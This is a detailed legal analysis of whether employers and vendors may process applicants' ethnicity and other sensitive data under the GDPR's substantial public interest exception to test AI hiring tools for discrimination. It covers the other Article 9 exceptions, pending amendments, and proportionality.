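# Using the GDPR's substantial public interest exception to process sensitive data for fairness in AI hiring

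## Why testing a hiring tool for discrimination needs sensitive data

Employers now use AI tools to sort job applications, and to find out whether such a tool disadvantages an ethnic or religious group, someone usually has to know which applicants belong to that group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, has applied since 25 May 2018 and in principle forbids organisations to use such information. Article 9(1) lists it as special category data, along with other sensitive personal data such as health and sexual orientation. The substantial public interest exception in Article 9(2)(g) lifts the ban where a proportionate law with safeguards allows the use for reasons of substantial public interest. On 27 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's general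 law on artificial intelligence, and gave employers that use these tools an authorisation that only certain makers of AI systems had before.

### An employer with a bought-in tool

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 250 AI tools for human resources departments and puts the average number of candidates per job posting at over 100. Some of the tools place advertisements or score video interviews. Others extract information from CVs and rate each applicant against the job description.

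An employer might receive several hundred applications for a customer service job and use a CV-rating tool it has bought to make the first cut. The tool scores every applicant, and a recruiter reads only the applications with the highest scores. The application form doesn't ask for applicants' ethnicity, so neither the employer nor the vendor knows it. If a rejected applicant then asks whether the tool turns away people from ethnic minorities more often than others, the employer has no way to answer.

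A hiring tool can discriminate directly or indirectly. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, as a tool would if it deducted points from applicants for being recorded as Roma on the application form. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. A preference for applicants who live near the office does not refer to ethnic origin, but it may exclude most members of a minority that lives on the other side of town. Whether the preference is unlawful then depends on the employer's reasons for it, so a measured disadvantage does not by itself prove discrimination.

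### Why deleting the ethnicity column does not help

Suppose the vendor trained the tool on the employer's records of past hires. Most of those people lived in the north of the city, while most residents of Moroccan descent live in the south. The records include postcodes, and the tool learned to give extra points for northern ones. If the records also have an ethnicity column that the tool never used, deleting it changes no scores. If the tool did use that column and the vendor retrains it without the column, the postcode will take over much of the weight ethnicity had, because it carries much of the same information.

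The postcode is a proxy, a feature that carries information about membership of a protected group. Deleting it too would not solve the problem, because children often go to school near home, so the name of a secondary school can reveal roughly the same thing. Fabris and colleagues point out that names and spoken languages in CVs may correlate heavily with certain migration backgrounds, and that commuting distance may affect ethnic groups unequally because past discrimination has shaped where people live. A vendor that removed every such feature would have little of the CV left to score.

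Deleting the ethnicity column also makes the bias impossible to measure. The employer can still count how many applicants from each postcode the tool passed on, but southern postcodes contain majority applicants too, and minority applicants from the north may fare worse than their neighbours. To compare selection rates, the share of each group's applicants whom the tool passes on to the next stage, the employer needs a file that records both ethnicity and the tool's decision for enough applicants.

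Finding out which features act as proxies for ethnicity also requires sensitive data. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, describes two methods. The tester can calculate how strongly each feature correlates with ethnicity, or try to predict ethnicity from the features together. If the prediction is accurate, the features act as a proxy. The second method is more thorough, because features that reveal nothing individually may reveal a lot in combination. Both methods require the true ethnicity of the people in the file, however many features the system has.

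Van Bekkum's example is based on a real audit at the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live with their parents receive less money, and the agency wants to catch those who register a false address. In the example, a system picks out likely cheats using three criteria that don't obviously relate to ethnicity: type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. The auditors in the real case had no data on ethnicity, so they tested for bias against groups that discrimination law does not protect, which could give only a first impression. Van Bekkum thinks published statistics on ethnicity by postcode would probably not have filled the gap, because they describe the general population rather than the students who received a grant. An employer testing a hiring tool has the same problem, because people who apply for a customer service job are not a random sample of their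 neighbourhoods.

Some useful checks don't require anyone's ethnicity. Researchers have long sent employers pairs of applications that differ only in the name, and Fabris and colleagues cite such studies in which black applicants heard back less often than otherwise identical white ones. An employer could run invented pairs through its tool in the same way. This would show how the tool reacts to the one detail that differs, so the method is good at catching direct discrimination. But it would reveal little about how the tool treats real applicants, whose addresses, schools and work histories all differ at once, and a test that varied only the name would miss any effect of postcode.

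### Who is who under the two laws

The GDPR applies to personal data, which Article 4 defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". An applicant's score is personal data, and so is a row in a test file with a candidate number in place of a name, as long as the employer can trace the number back. The definition has been debated in current negotiations on amending the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the definition as it is, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

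The controller is the organisation that decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how personal data are processed. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. An employer that uses outside software normally remains the controller. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *MK v K GmbH* (2024), a German company had loaded staff data into Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, and the referring German court treated the company as controller. Running the software abroad does not avoid the GDPR, because the regulation covers the activities of any EU establishment wherever the processing takes place, as set out in *CHAPTER I*, the copy of its opening chapter from Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD.

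The AI Act has its own two roles, provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The two sets of roles combine differently in different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Role under the GDPR | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The employer shortlists with the vendor's tool | Employer: controller. Vendor: usually processor | Employer: deployer. Vendor: provider |
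| The vendor reuses applicants' data to improve the product it sells to others | Vendor: controller for that reuse | Vendor: provider |
| The employer builds its own tool, or commissions one, and runs it under its own name | Employer: controller | Employer: provider and deployer |

A company's role under the GDPR determines whether it must justify a bias test. If the employer asks the vendor to run the test on the employer's applicants, the employer needs the exception, even though the vendor does all the technical work. If the vendor recruits its own participants to test its product, the vendor needs the exception.

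### The ban, and the two conditions for getting past it

The prohibition in Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, covers data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Processing" means any operation on data, so the ban applies to asking applicants for such data, storing their answers and comparing the answers with the tool's scores. A good motive does not exempt the processing from the ban. The Court of Justice explains that the ban is strict because using such sensitive data can interfere particularly seriously with fundamental rights.

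Article 9's ban only partly overlaps with discrimination law. EU directives protect six characteristics, and van Bekkum counts four of them as special category data: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. The other two, age and gender, fall outside Article 9. An employer can therefore check how its tool treats women but may lack the data to check how it treats Muslims.

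Article 9(2) contains ten exceptions, including explicit consent. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude in *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* that consent would usually be invalid for testing a hiring tool for discrimination, because people who want the job may feel they have to agree.

Besides an exception under Article 9(2), the controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1), which every use of personal data requires. In case C-667/21, decided in December 2023, a German health insurance medical service had assessed its own employee's fitness for work. The Court of Justice held that the use of his health data had to satisfy both the occupational medicine exception in Article 9(2)(h) and at least one basis in Article 6(1). The ruling concerns only point (h), but datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data protection law site, reads it as applying to all special category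 data. *MK v K GmbH* supports this reading, because the Court there required employment rules, including agreements between a company and its works council, to comply with Articles 5, 6 and 9 together. An employer that relies on Article 9(2)(g) should therefore assume that it also needs a basis in Article 6(1).

The appropriate Article 6 basis depends on the controller. A private employer will most likely rely on its legitimate interests, which requires it to check that applicants' interests do not outweigh its own. Public authorities cannot use that basis for their official tasks and would rely on the basis for tasks in the public interest, which must be grounded in law. A vendor whose tool counts as high-risk under the AI Act could in time rely on a legal obligation, since the Act will require it to examine its data for bias. An employer that only uses the tool has no such obligation under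 Article 4a of the Act, which permits testing but does not require it. The GDPR continues to apply alongside the AI Act under Article 2(7) of the Act, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### The elements of Article 9(2)(g)

The exception is a single clause with six requirements, and they do not all bear on the employer.

| Element | Key words | What must meet it |
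|---|---|---|
| Necessity | "necessary" | The processing |
| Substantial public interest | "for reasons of substantial public interest" | The purpose of the processing |
| Basis in law | "on the basis of Union or Member State law" | An EU or national law |
| Proportionality | "proportionate to the aim pursued" | That law |
| Essence of the right | "respect the essence of the right to data protection" | That law |
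| Safeguards | "suitable and specific measures" | That law, and then whoever relies on it |

Whether ethnicity data is necessary depends on the particular test. It is not necessary if the employer could measure the bias well enough with less sensitive data. In *MK v K GmbH*, the Court held that national judges must review necessity in full, and it warned employers and works councils against weakening data protection through compromises made for economic or practical reasons.

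"Substantial public interest" is a higher standard than the "public interest" in Article 6. An employer's wish to avoid lawsuits or bad press is a private interest and would not meet it. The public interest must come from the test's benefits to applicants and to equal access to work.

The remaining four elements concern the EU or national law that authorises the processing. Legislators must weigh the intrusion against the aim, leave the core of data protection intact and include specific protections, such as limits on access or a duty to delete the data. Without such a law, an employer cannot rely on the exception, however good its security, reasons or internal policies. Van Bekkum similarly argues that Article 9(2)(g) would have had no legal effect for providers without the AI Act's original provision on bias testing.

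Employers also take a risk if they rely on a national law that authorises bias testing without real safeguards. The Court held in *MK v K GmbH* that national courts must disregard employment data rules that fall short of the GDPR's conditions. That ruling concerned rules under Article 88, the GDPR's provision on employment, but the reasoning would seem to apply to such a law as well. If a court disregarded the law, the employer would have processed the data without a valid exception.

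### The order of decisions

An employer or vendor does best to take the decisions in this order, because an early "no" can make the later work pointless. It is also best to write down each answer, because Article 5(2) requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance.

1. Decide who is the controller for the test, and whether that organisation is a provider or a deployer under the AI Act. An authorising law may cover one and not the other.
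2. Name the characteristics to test for. If the only concern is gender or age, Article 9 drops out and an Article 6 basis will do.
3. Check whether a different exception in Article 9(2) already fits, for instance the explicit consent of volunteers who have not applied for any job.
4. If none does, state the public interest in concrete terms, such as preventing the tool from excluding ethnic minority applicants for a given kind of job. "Fairness" in general is too vague to measure necessity against.
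5. Find an authorising law that covers this controller, these data and this purpose. It may be an EU law, a law of the member state or, for a British employer, a UK one. Without one, Article 9(2)(g) is closed.
6. Choose the Article 6 basis.
7. Show that other data would not do the job, before collecting any answers from applicants.
8. Settle how to collect the data, who may see them and when to delete them, and which changes to the tool the findings may lead to.

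## Which data are covered and which other exceptions are open to an employer

An employer does not need an authorising law under Article 9(2)(g) if its test uses no special category data or if another exception in Article 9(2) applies. It should check both conditions early, though a test on ethnicity is unlikely to meet either.

### Which characteristics fall under Article 9

The table sets the characteristics that EU equality law protects beside those that Article 9(1) lists.

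| Characteristic | EU equality directives on employment | Article 9(1) GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Protected | Special category |
| Religion or belief | Protected | Special category |
| Disability | Protected | Special category, as health data |
| Sexual orientation | Protected | Special category |
| Sex | Protected | Not listed |
| Age | Protected | Not listed |
| Political opinions, trade union membership | Not protected, though some national laws add them | Special category |

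To test the tool for sex or age bias, the employer can often use the forms of address and dates of birth in the applications, as long as it tells applicants about the test. Article 9 applies when the employer combines sex or age with a characteristic the article covers, such as religion. For example, testing whether the tool disadvantages Muslim women in particular requires data on applicants' religion, so the employer needs an exception.

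Article 9 does not list disability, but recital 35 of the GDPR gives it as an example of health data. An applicant who asks for extra time in an online assessment because of dyslexia has therefore given the employer special category data, even if the form did not ask about health. An applicant's pregnancy is also health data, although equality law treats a disadvantage because of pregnancy as sex discrimination. The employer needs an exception to compare pregnant applicants with the rest, but not to compare men with women.

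### Ethnicity guessed from a name

Guesses about a person's ethnicity are special category data too. Software can estimate from a first name and surname how likely someone is to be of Moroccan descent. An employer that has no ethnicity data could use these estimates to compare the tool's decisions across groups without asking anyone about their ethnicity.

The leading ruling is the Court of Justice's judgment of 1 August 2022 in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law on conflicts of interest required people in certain public positions to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published declarations on its website, including the name of the declarant's spouse or partner. Article 9 does not list partners' names, but a reader can often deduce the declarant's sexual orientation by comparing the two names. The Court held that publishing such data was processing of special category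 data, because Article 9 also protects information that reveals a sensitive characteristic indirectly, through comparison or deduction. Software that infers ethnicity from surnames makes the same kind of deduction and stores the result.

The ban on processing sensitive data covers guesses even when they are wrong. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), a July 2023 case about Facebook's collection of data from other websites, the Court held that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the controller is trying to obtain sensitive information. An applicant who took a Moroccan surname on marriage and one who was born with it therefore have the same protection against being labelled by ethnic origin.

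Read literally, these rulings cover almost every CV, because a reader could deduce ethnic origin from an applicant's name, school or languages. It is unclear whether an employer needs an Article 9 exception simply to read applications. The employer clearly needs one for a bias test that records each applicant's ethnicity, and probably also needs one if it estimates each applicant's ethnicity from the population of their postcode area. Comparing selection rates between postcodes, without assigning anyone to an ethnic group, is less likely to fall under Article 9.

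The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection authority, took a similar view of inferred ethnicity. Its *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports on audits it carried out between August 2023 and May 2024 at companies that make such tools. Several of the companies predicted candidates' gender and ethnicity, usually from the name and sometimes from other parts of the profile. They did not always treat the predictions as special category data or identify an exception. The ICO held that information "intentionally inferred in this way is still special category data". The word "intentionally" makes this narrower than the Court's reading, but a bias test that infers ethnicity does so intentionally, so both readings cover the inferred data.

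The ICO considers inferred data too inaccurate for monitoring bias and concludes that using them for this purpose does not comply with data protection law, so an exception would not make the practice acceptable to it. It told the companies to collect accurate information lawfully instead.

The audits also show why candidates might object to the practice. One company, acting as controller, guessed candidates' ethnicity from their names to check its scoring tool for bias. Its privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies, which referred them back, so nobody told them about the guessing. Another company offered recruiters a search tool that could filter people in or out by guessed gender and ethnicity. The ICO thought this was unlikely to be fair or to have a lawful basis.

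### Explicit consent

An employer could seek consent under Article 9(2)(a) by adding a question about ethnicity to the application form and asking permission to use the answer in a bias test. But applicants who want the job may not feel free to refuse, and recital 43 says that consent should not serve as a basis where there is a clear imbalance between the parties. The employer can promise that recruiters will never see the answers, but applicants who expect discrimination have the most reason to doubt that promise.

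Refusals would be a problem even if the consent were valid. Suppose the tool selects 90 of 300 majority applicants (30%) and 12 of 60 applicants of Moroccan descent (20%). The employer then asks everyone about their ethnicity. All the selected applicants answer, but among those rejected, only half of the majority applicants (105 of 210) and a quarter of the applicants of Moroccan descent (12 of 48) do. In the resulting data, the tool selected 90 of 195 majority applicants (46%) and 12 of 24 applicants of Moroccan descent (50%), so the minority seems to do slightly better. The employer can see that many rejected applicants didn't answer, but it can't correct the figures because it doesn't know which group they belong to.

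Consent is also hard to rely on. The ICO expects it to be specific and granular, with a clear opt-in. Organisations should log it, refresh it at intervals and make it as easy to withdraw as to give. An applicant who changes their mind halfway through the test can withdraw their record. Article 9(2)(a) also allows EU or national law to rule out consent for certain uses.

Consent works best when people want nothing from the company asking for it. A vendor can pay volunteers to submit their real CVs to its tool and state their ethnicity. If they can leave the study at any time without losing anything, their consent is probably valid. Such a study can reveal a serious fault before the vendor sells the tool. But an employer can't use it to learn how the tool treated its own applicants, because the volunteers may differ from them in education, experience and other ways.

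A survey after the hiring decision lies somewhere in between. The ICO suggests an optional survey of this kind, and one maker of game-based assessments sent candidates a survey after they finished the game. Asking later removes some of the pressure, though a rejected applicant may still hope to apply again. An optional survey does not have to rely on consent as its legal exception. If a law authorises the test, the employer can let people skip the question as a safeguard, and the test's lawfulness does not depend on whether each applicant consented freely.

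### Employment law obligations

Article 9(2)(b) allows processing that is necessary to carry out obligations or exercise specific rights under employment, social security and social protection law. EU or national law, or a collective agreement under national law, must authorise the processing and provide appropriate safeguards.

This exception fits the case of the applicant with dyslexia. EU equality law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled people, including in recruitment. An employer can't decide whether to give the applicant extra time without knowing why they need it, so it may use that information to arrange the assessment.

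Point (b), the employment law exception, helps with a bias test only where a national law or a collective agreement deals specifically with such data. An employer could argue that the ban on discrimination is itself an employment law obligation, and that it cannot comply without measuring bias. The argument has some force, because an employer can be liable for indirect discrimination that it never noticed. But point (b) also requires a law or collective agreement that authorises the processing and provides safeguards. A general ban on discrimination does not authorise anyone to record applicants' ethnicity, and it contains no rules on who may see the data or when to delete them.

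The only real advantage of Article 9(2)(b) over Article 9(2)(g) is that a collective agreement can authorise the processing, whereas Article 9(2)(g) requires a law. A sector's unions and employers could in principle agree on a testing procedure with safeguards, if national law gives them that power. Under *MK v K GmbH*, their agreement could not relax the GDPR's standards.

Some employers already hold ethnicity data on the people they have hired, collected to monitor workforce equality. The ICO regards such data as more accurate than guesses, but thinks reusing them to test a tool is unlikely to comply with purpose limitation, the rule that restricts new uses of data collected for something else. The data would also be of little use for calculating selection rates, because they leave out applicants who weren't hired.

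### Data that applicants have made public

Article 9(2)(e) lifts the ban for data that the person has "manifestly made public". If an applicant mentions on a public networking profile that they chair an association of Moroccan students, the employer could argue that it may copy this into its test file.

In *Meta Platforms*, the Court held that information entered on a website or app counts as manifestly made public only if the person explicitly chose, in full knowledge of the facts, to make it accessible to an unlimited number of people. A CV sent to one employer does not meet that standard. Neither does ethnicity that an employer infers from a surname on a public profile, because the person published only the name.

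Even where the exception applies, the other GDPR rules remain in force. The ICO found that some companies had built candidate databases by copying public profiles in bulk, and not all of them could show that the new use was compatible with the purpose for which the profiles were first collected. One company had every candidate's name and email address but did not inform them, claiming that this would take disproportionate effort. The ICO rejected that claim and recommended informing people within one month.

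Point (e) might allow the employer to use what applicants have said in public about their ethnicity. But perhaps only a handful of several hundred applicants will have done so, too few for a test file, and they are unlikely to resemble the others.

### Legal claims

Article 9(2)(f) covers processing that is necessary to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. If a rejected applicant sues for ethnic discrimination, both sides can use the applicant's ethnicity, because the claim depends on it. The employer may also have good reason to use other applicants' ethnicity. Under EU equality law, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none, and a comparison of selection rates across ethnic groups may be its best evidence.

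The exception is therefore most useful to an employer that already holds the data lawfully and needs to analyse them for a case. Asking several hundred other applicants for their ethnicity to defend one claim is harder to justify, because they are not parties to the dispute and have no duty to answer, and the employer may have other evidence, such as a test with pairs of invented applications.

For point (f) to apply, a legal claim should be actual or at least concretely foreseeable, but routine testing takes place before anyone has complained. If an employer could rely on point (f) just to be ready for future claims, the exception would permit much of what the ban prohibits, because almost any record about an applicant might be useful in a lawsuit one day.

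### Research and statistics

Article 9(2)(j) permits processing necessary for scientific research or statistical purposes. Like point (g), it requires an EU or national law that is proportionate and contains safeguards, so an employer would still have to find an authorising law. It can suit a university studying hiring tools at several employers, if national research law covers the project.

An employer's own test does not fit either purpose well. It comes close to statistics, because a selection rate is an aggregate figure that describes no individual. But under recital 162 the controller may not use the results, or the personal data behind them, to support decisions about particular people. An employer stays within that limit if it measures a gap and publishes a percentage, but exceeds it if it then uses the same file to change some applicants' scores. Adjusting the tool for future applicants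 falls between these cases, so an employer that plans to do so would do better not to rely on this exception.

Research usually aims at knowledge that others can use, whereas a confidential check on one company's software serves that company. The pending GDPR reform would make this aim explicit. The Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of June 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would require scientific research to aim to contribute to society's general knowledge and wellbeing and produce verifiable and transparent results. The research may also serve a commercial interest, so a vendor that publishes its methods and findings could qualify.

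The four remaining exceptions cover emergencies in which someone cannot consent, the use of members' data by non-profit bodies such as churches and unions, health care and occupational medicine, and public health. None of them fits a bias test on job applicants.

### The pending amendment of Article 9

The list of exceptions may soon grow. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on the AI Act, which added Article 4a, is already in force, but the part on data protection is not. White describes new provisions in the Council's October 2026 mandate that cover the use of sensitive data for training AI models and for biometric verification (confirming a person's identity from, for example, their face).

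The exception for AI would become Article 9(2)(k). In an April 2026 note, the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed limiting it to sensitive data whose presence is "incidental and residual", and the June draft mandate adopted that wording. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the same limit in the October mandate. Companies would not be allowed to collect the data on purpose, and would have to delete any they found. If deletion were technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

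The new exception could help a vendor training a CV-rating tool. Among thousands of old applications, some will mention a long illness or volunteering for a church, even if the vendor has tried to filter out such details. The remaining traces would not make the training unlawful, as long as the vendor removed those it found. According to the June draft, the exception would not cover sensitive data that people supply to the system once it is in use, such as an applicant's mention of union membership in a CV that the employer feeds into the tool.

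Fairness testing, by contrast, requires the tester to collect ethnicity deliberately, link it to the tool's decisions and keep it until the analysis is complete. A recital in the Council of the EU's June draft rules out the new exception where sensitive data are necessary for the purpose of the processing. It refers controllers to the existing exceptions, or to other EU law such as the AI Act's rules on bias detection and correction. The new exception could even hinder testing, because a vendor that relied on it and then found an ethnicity column in its training data would have to remove the column, unless it had a separate authorisation to keep it for testing.

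Another proposed change, a new Article 88bis, would state that companies can rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when developing or operating AI. In a critical reading, noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that this would make such processing lawful almost automatically. Cornelißen reads the article as keeping the duty to weigh the company's interests against those of the people concerned. The June draft supports Cornelißen's reading and gives detecting and removing bias as an example of an interest that may benefit those people. That would strengthen an employer's Article 6 basis for a bias test, but the Article 9 ban would remain.

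The mandate would also treat pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, as not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind the codes. The GDPR might then not apply to an independent researcher who received the employer's test file in that form. It would still apply to a vendor or auditor that processes the file on the employer's behalf, and the employer would still need an exception to collect the answers.

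None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must agree on its position before it can start negotiations with the Council, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that in February 2027. In early October 2026, Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, wrote that the camps in Parliament were still far apart.

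## Whether equality in hiring is a substantial public interest and a proportionate one

None of the other exceptions suits a routine bias test on job applicants, which leaves the substantial public interest exception in Article 9(2)(g). That exception fits only if equality in hiring is a substantial public interest and a law that lets employers use applicants' ethnicity, religion or health data is a proportionate way to pursue it.

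A law can serve a public interest and still use disproportionate means. In case C-184/20, on Lithuania's declarations of private interests, the Court of Justice accepted that preventing conflicts of interest and corruption among public officials serves the public interest. But it held that Lithuania could not publish the names of officials' partners online for that purpose, and that a shortage of staff to check the declarations could not justify the intrusion.

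Legislators have to answer both questions before employers do, because Article 9(2)(g) requires the authorising law to be proportionate. Employers still need to know the arguments, because data protection authorities, works councils and applicants may ask why an employer wants the data.

### Why equality qualifies

The GDPR does not define "substantial public interest". EU and national legislators decide which aims qualify, and courts can review their choice. The best guide to whether equality in hiring qualifies is therefore the weight that EU law gives to equality.

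*My Kind of Woman* (2024), a paper on gender stereotypes in AI, traces the principle of equality to the EU's founding treaties. Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists equality among the EU's values. Article 10 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union commits the EU to combating discrimination in all its policies, including data protection, on the same six grounds that the equality directives cover.

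The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects equality as a right. Article 21 prohibits discrimination on any ground, including ethnic origin, religion, disability and sexual orientation. Article 23 requires equality between women and men in all areas, including employment. The Court of Justice applied Article 21 to recruitment in *Egenberger* (2018). A German Protestant welfare organisation had advertised a job for church members and did not interview an applicant who belonged to no church. The Court held that applicants can rely on Article 21 directly in such a dispute, even though the employer is a private body.

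Three directives set out the equality rules for employment: Directive 2000/43 on racial and ethnic origin, Directive 2000/78 on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, and Directive 2006/54 on sex. All three cover selection criteria and recruitment conditions, so they apply to the rules a hiring tool uses to sort CVs. The preambles to the two directives from 2000 let member states accept statistics as evidence of indirect discrimination. Statistics on ethnic groups require data on ethnicity, so processing that data is closely connected to the aim of equality in hiring.

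The support varies by characteristic. Article 23 and the directive on sex matter only when a test combines sex with a characteristic that Article 9 covers. The support is weaker for political opinions and union membership because the EU's equality directives do not protect them. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (Ruohonen, 2024) notes that Belgium, Croatia, Finland and France have added union membership to their own lists. An employer that wants to test for bias against union members has a good argument in those countries, but elsewhere it would have to rely on the open wording of Article 21.

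EU legislators also addressed bias testing itself, first in 2024. Under *Recital 70* of the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems may use special category data to detect and correct bias, as a matter of substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR. The recital mentions the public interest only in passing and covers only providers.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added Article 4a, is more direct. According to its recital 9, bias detection and correction "constitute a substantial public interest" because they protect people from the harmful effects of bias, including discrimination. The legislators extended the authorisation to deployers because, according to the same recital, bias can result from what a deployer does with a system. Suppose a vendor tests its CV-rating tool and finds no gap between ethnic groups. An employer then sets the tool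 to favour applicants who live within ten kilometres of the office, and a gap appears. The vendor has no ethnicity data on that employer's applicants and may never learn about the setting, so only the employer can find the problem.

Scholars reached much the same view before legislators did. Van Bekkum's dissertation, *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes a 2023 article written with Zuiderveen Borgesius. A footnote in the dissertation describes collecting data for equality purposes as likely to be a substantial public interest, citing Jozefien Van Caeneghem's book on ethnic data and the Roma minority. A *Book Review* (2020) of that book reports broad agreement among scholars that fighting discrimination requires reliable ethnic data. In a scenario where developers correct ethnic bias in a recruitment system, Ruohonen also considers the public interest a reasonable assumption.

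Legislators outside the EU have made the same choice. The United Kingdom has an exception for equality monitoring, and van Bekkum lists Bahrain, Curaçao, Ghana, Jersey, Sint Maarten and South Africa as other jurisdictions whose data protection laws allow sensitive data to be used against discrimination. These laws do not bind anyone in the EU, but they show that the idea is not unique to the AI Act.

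### Objections to the aim

Courts read exceptions to the ban on processing special category data narrowly. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) start from this rule in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*, a Dutch version of their argument, and the Court of Justice confirmed it in *Meta Platforms*. The drafting history also seems to support a narrow reading. In 2013 the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency suggested that the GDPR could state explicitly that organisations may collect such data to combat discrimination, but the legislators did not adopt this.

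But a narrow reading limits what an employer may do under the exception without making equality a less important aim. The legislators' silence in the GDPR is also weak evidence, because they designed Article 9(2)(g) to let later laws name the aims. The AI Act is such a law, and it does for bias in AI systems roughly what the Agency had wanted for discrimination in general.

The employer's motives are a more serious difficulty. A company that tests its hiring tool also protects itself against lawsuits and bad publicity, and a vendor hopes to sell a better product. For this reason, Van Bekkum doubts whether a private organisation can rely on the public interest basis in Article 6(1)(e), which legislators seem to have written mainly for the public sector. The same doubt might seem to apply to Article 9(2)(g).

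The wording of Article 9(2)(g) does not support limiting the exception to public bodies, because it concerns the reasons for the processing, whatever the type of organisation. Under Recital 56 of the GDPR, political parties, which are usually private associations, may compile data on people's political opinions during elections for reasons of public interest. The British *Data Protection Act 2018* includes a substantial public interest condition for identifying suitable people for senior positions to promote racial and ethnic diversity, and many of the organisations that fill such positions are private companies. Recital 9 of the European Union's 2026 regulation covers providers and deployers without distinguishing between public and private ones.

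A mixed motive is therefore harmless as long as the processing serves applicants, but the objection applies again when an employer or vendor uses the data only for its own benefit. In one of Ruohonen's scenarios, a company collects sensitive data to correct a recruitment system and later uses them for marketing, which breaches both the AI Act and the GDPR. Less obvious cases are more likely in practice. For example, a vendor might keep the ethnicity file after the test to help develop its next product, even though keeping it would not serve the applicants.

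Another objection is that, as the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998), recitals have no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from an act's provisions. So an employer cannot cite recital 9 to excuse processing that Article 4a does not allow.

Article 4a gives the binding permission, so the recital only has to explain the article's purpose, which is what courts normally use recitals for. It also records the conclusion the Parliament and the Council reached when they weighed the matter, and a court would probably hesitate to replace their view of what is important with its own. National legislators who want to authorise bias testing can also cite the recital, but they still have to write a law.

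The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the draft of Article 4a in January 2026. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) treats the article as a specific case of processing in the substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g). The position was less settled a year earlier, when *Algorithmic discrimination under the AI Act and the GDPR* (De Luca and Federico, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, attributed this reading only to "some" and described a shared uncertainty about it.

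The last objection, that a worthy aim does not justify every means, is correct. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU directive that required telecom companies to store data on everyone's calls and emails. The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was an aim of general interest, but held that no aim, however fundamental, could by itself make such a measure necessary.

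Lawyers dispute whether the GDPR is an obstacle to collecting equality data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Workplace Discrimination and Equal Opportunity* calls it a persistent myth that the GDPR prohibits employers from monitoring diversity, and argues that employers need such monitoring to comply with equality law where discrimination is pervasive. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius disagree with equality lawyers who suggest that the GDPR is no obstacle. The Forum makes a good case that the aim is important, but it does not follow that an employer may use any data that would help, because a general duty not to discriminate does not authorise any particular processing.

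### How courts test whether a law is proportionate

The proportionality requirement in Article 9(2)(g) resembles Article 52(1) of the Charter, which sets a similar condition for every law that limits a fundamental right. Data protection is such a right under Article 8. The test has three steps:

1. Suitability: the law must actually contribute to its aim.
2. Necessity: no less intrusive law would achieve the aim as effectively.
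3. Balancing: the gain must justify the intrusion that remains.

The proportionality test applies to the law as a whole, including all the organisations that might rely on it and all the data they might collect. Each employer must show separately that its own fairness test requires the data.

Suitability is the easiest part of proportionality to establish. An employer that compares selection rates across ethnic groups can discover a disadvantage it would otherwise miss, so a law that permits the comparison contributes to equality. The law can be suitable without achieving that aim fully. It may mostly attract conscientious employers, since an employer that suspects a problem has some reason not to look for evidence that a rejected applicant might use in court. A duty to test would therefore be more effective.

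Necessity is harder, because legislators could have chosen several less intrusive rules.

| Less intrusive rule | What it would avoid | Why it may achieve less |
|---|---|---|
| Allow testing only with consent | Recording anyone's ethnicity against their will | Consent from applicants is often invalid, and refusals can distort the result |
| Allow only tests with invented applications | Using real people's sensitive data | Such tests miss effects that arise from real combinations of address, school and work history |
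| Allow only anonymous or synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones | Linking results to a person | Someone must first collect real data to make realistic synthetic data, and their usefulness for testing is disputed |
| Let only an independent body hold the data | Giving the employer access to sensitive data | The body must still obtain the data, and its cost and practicality are uncertain |

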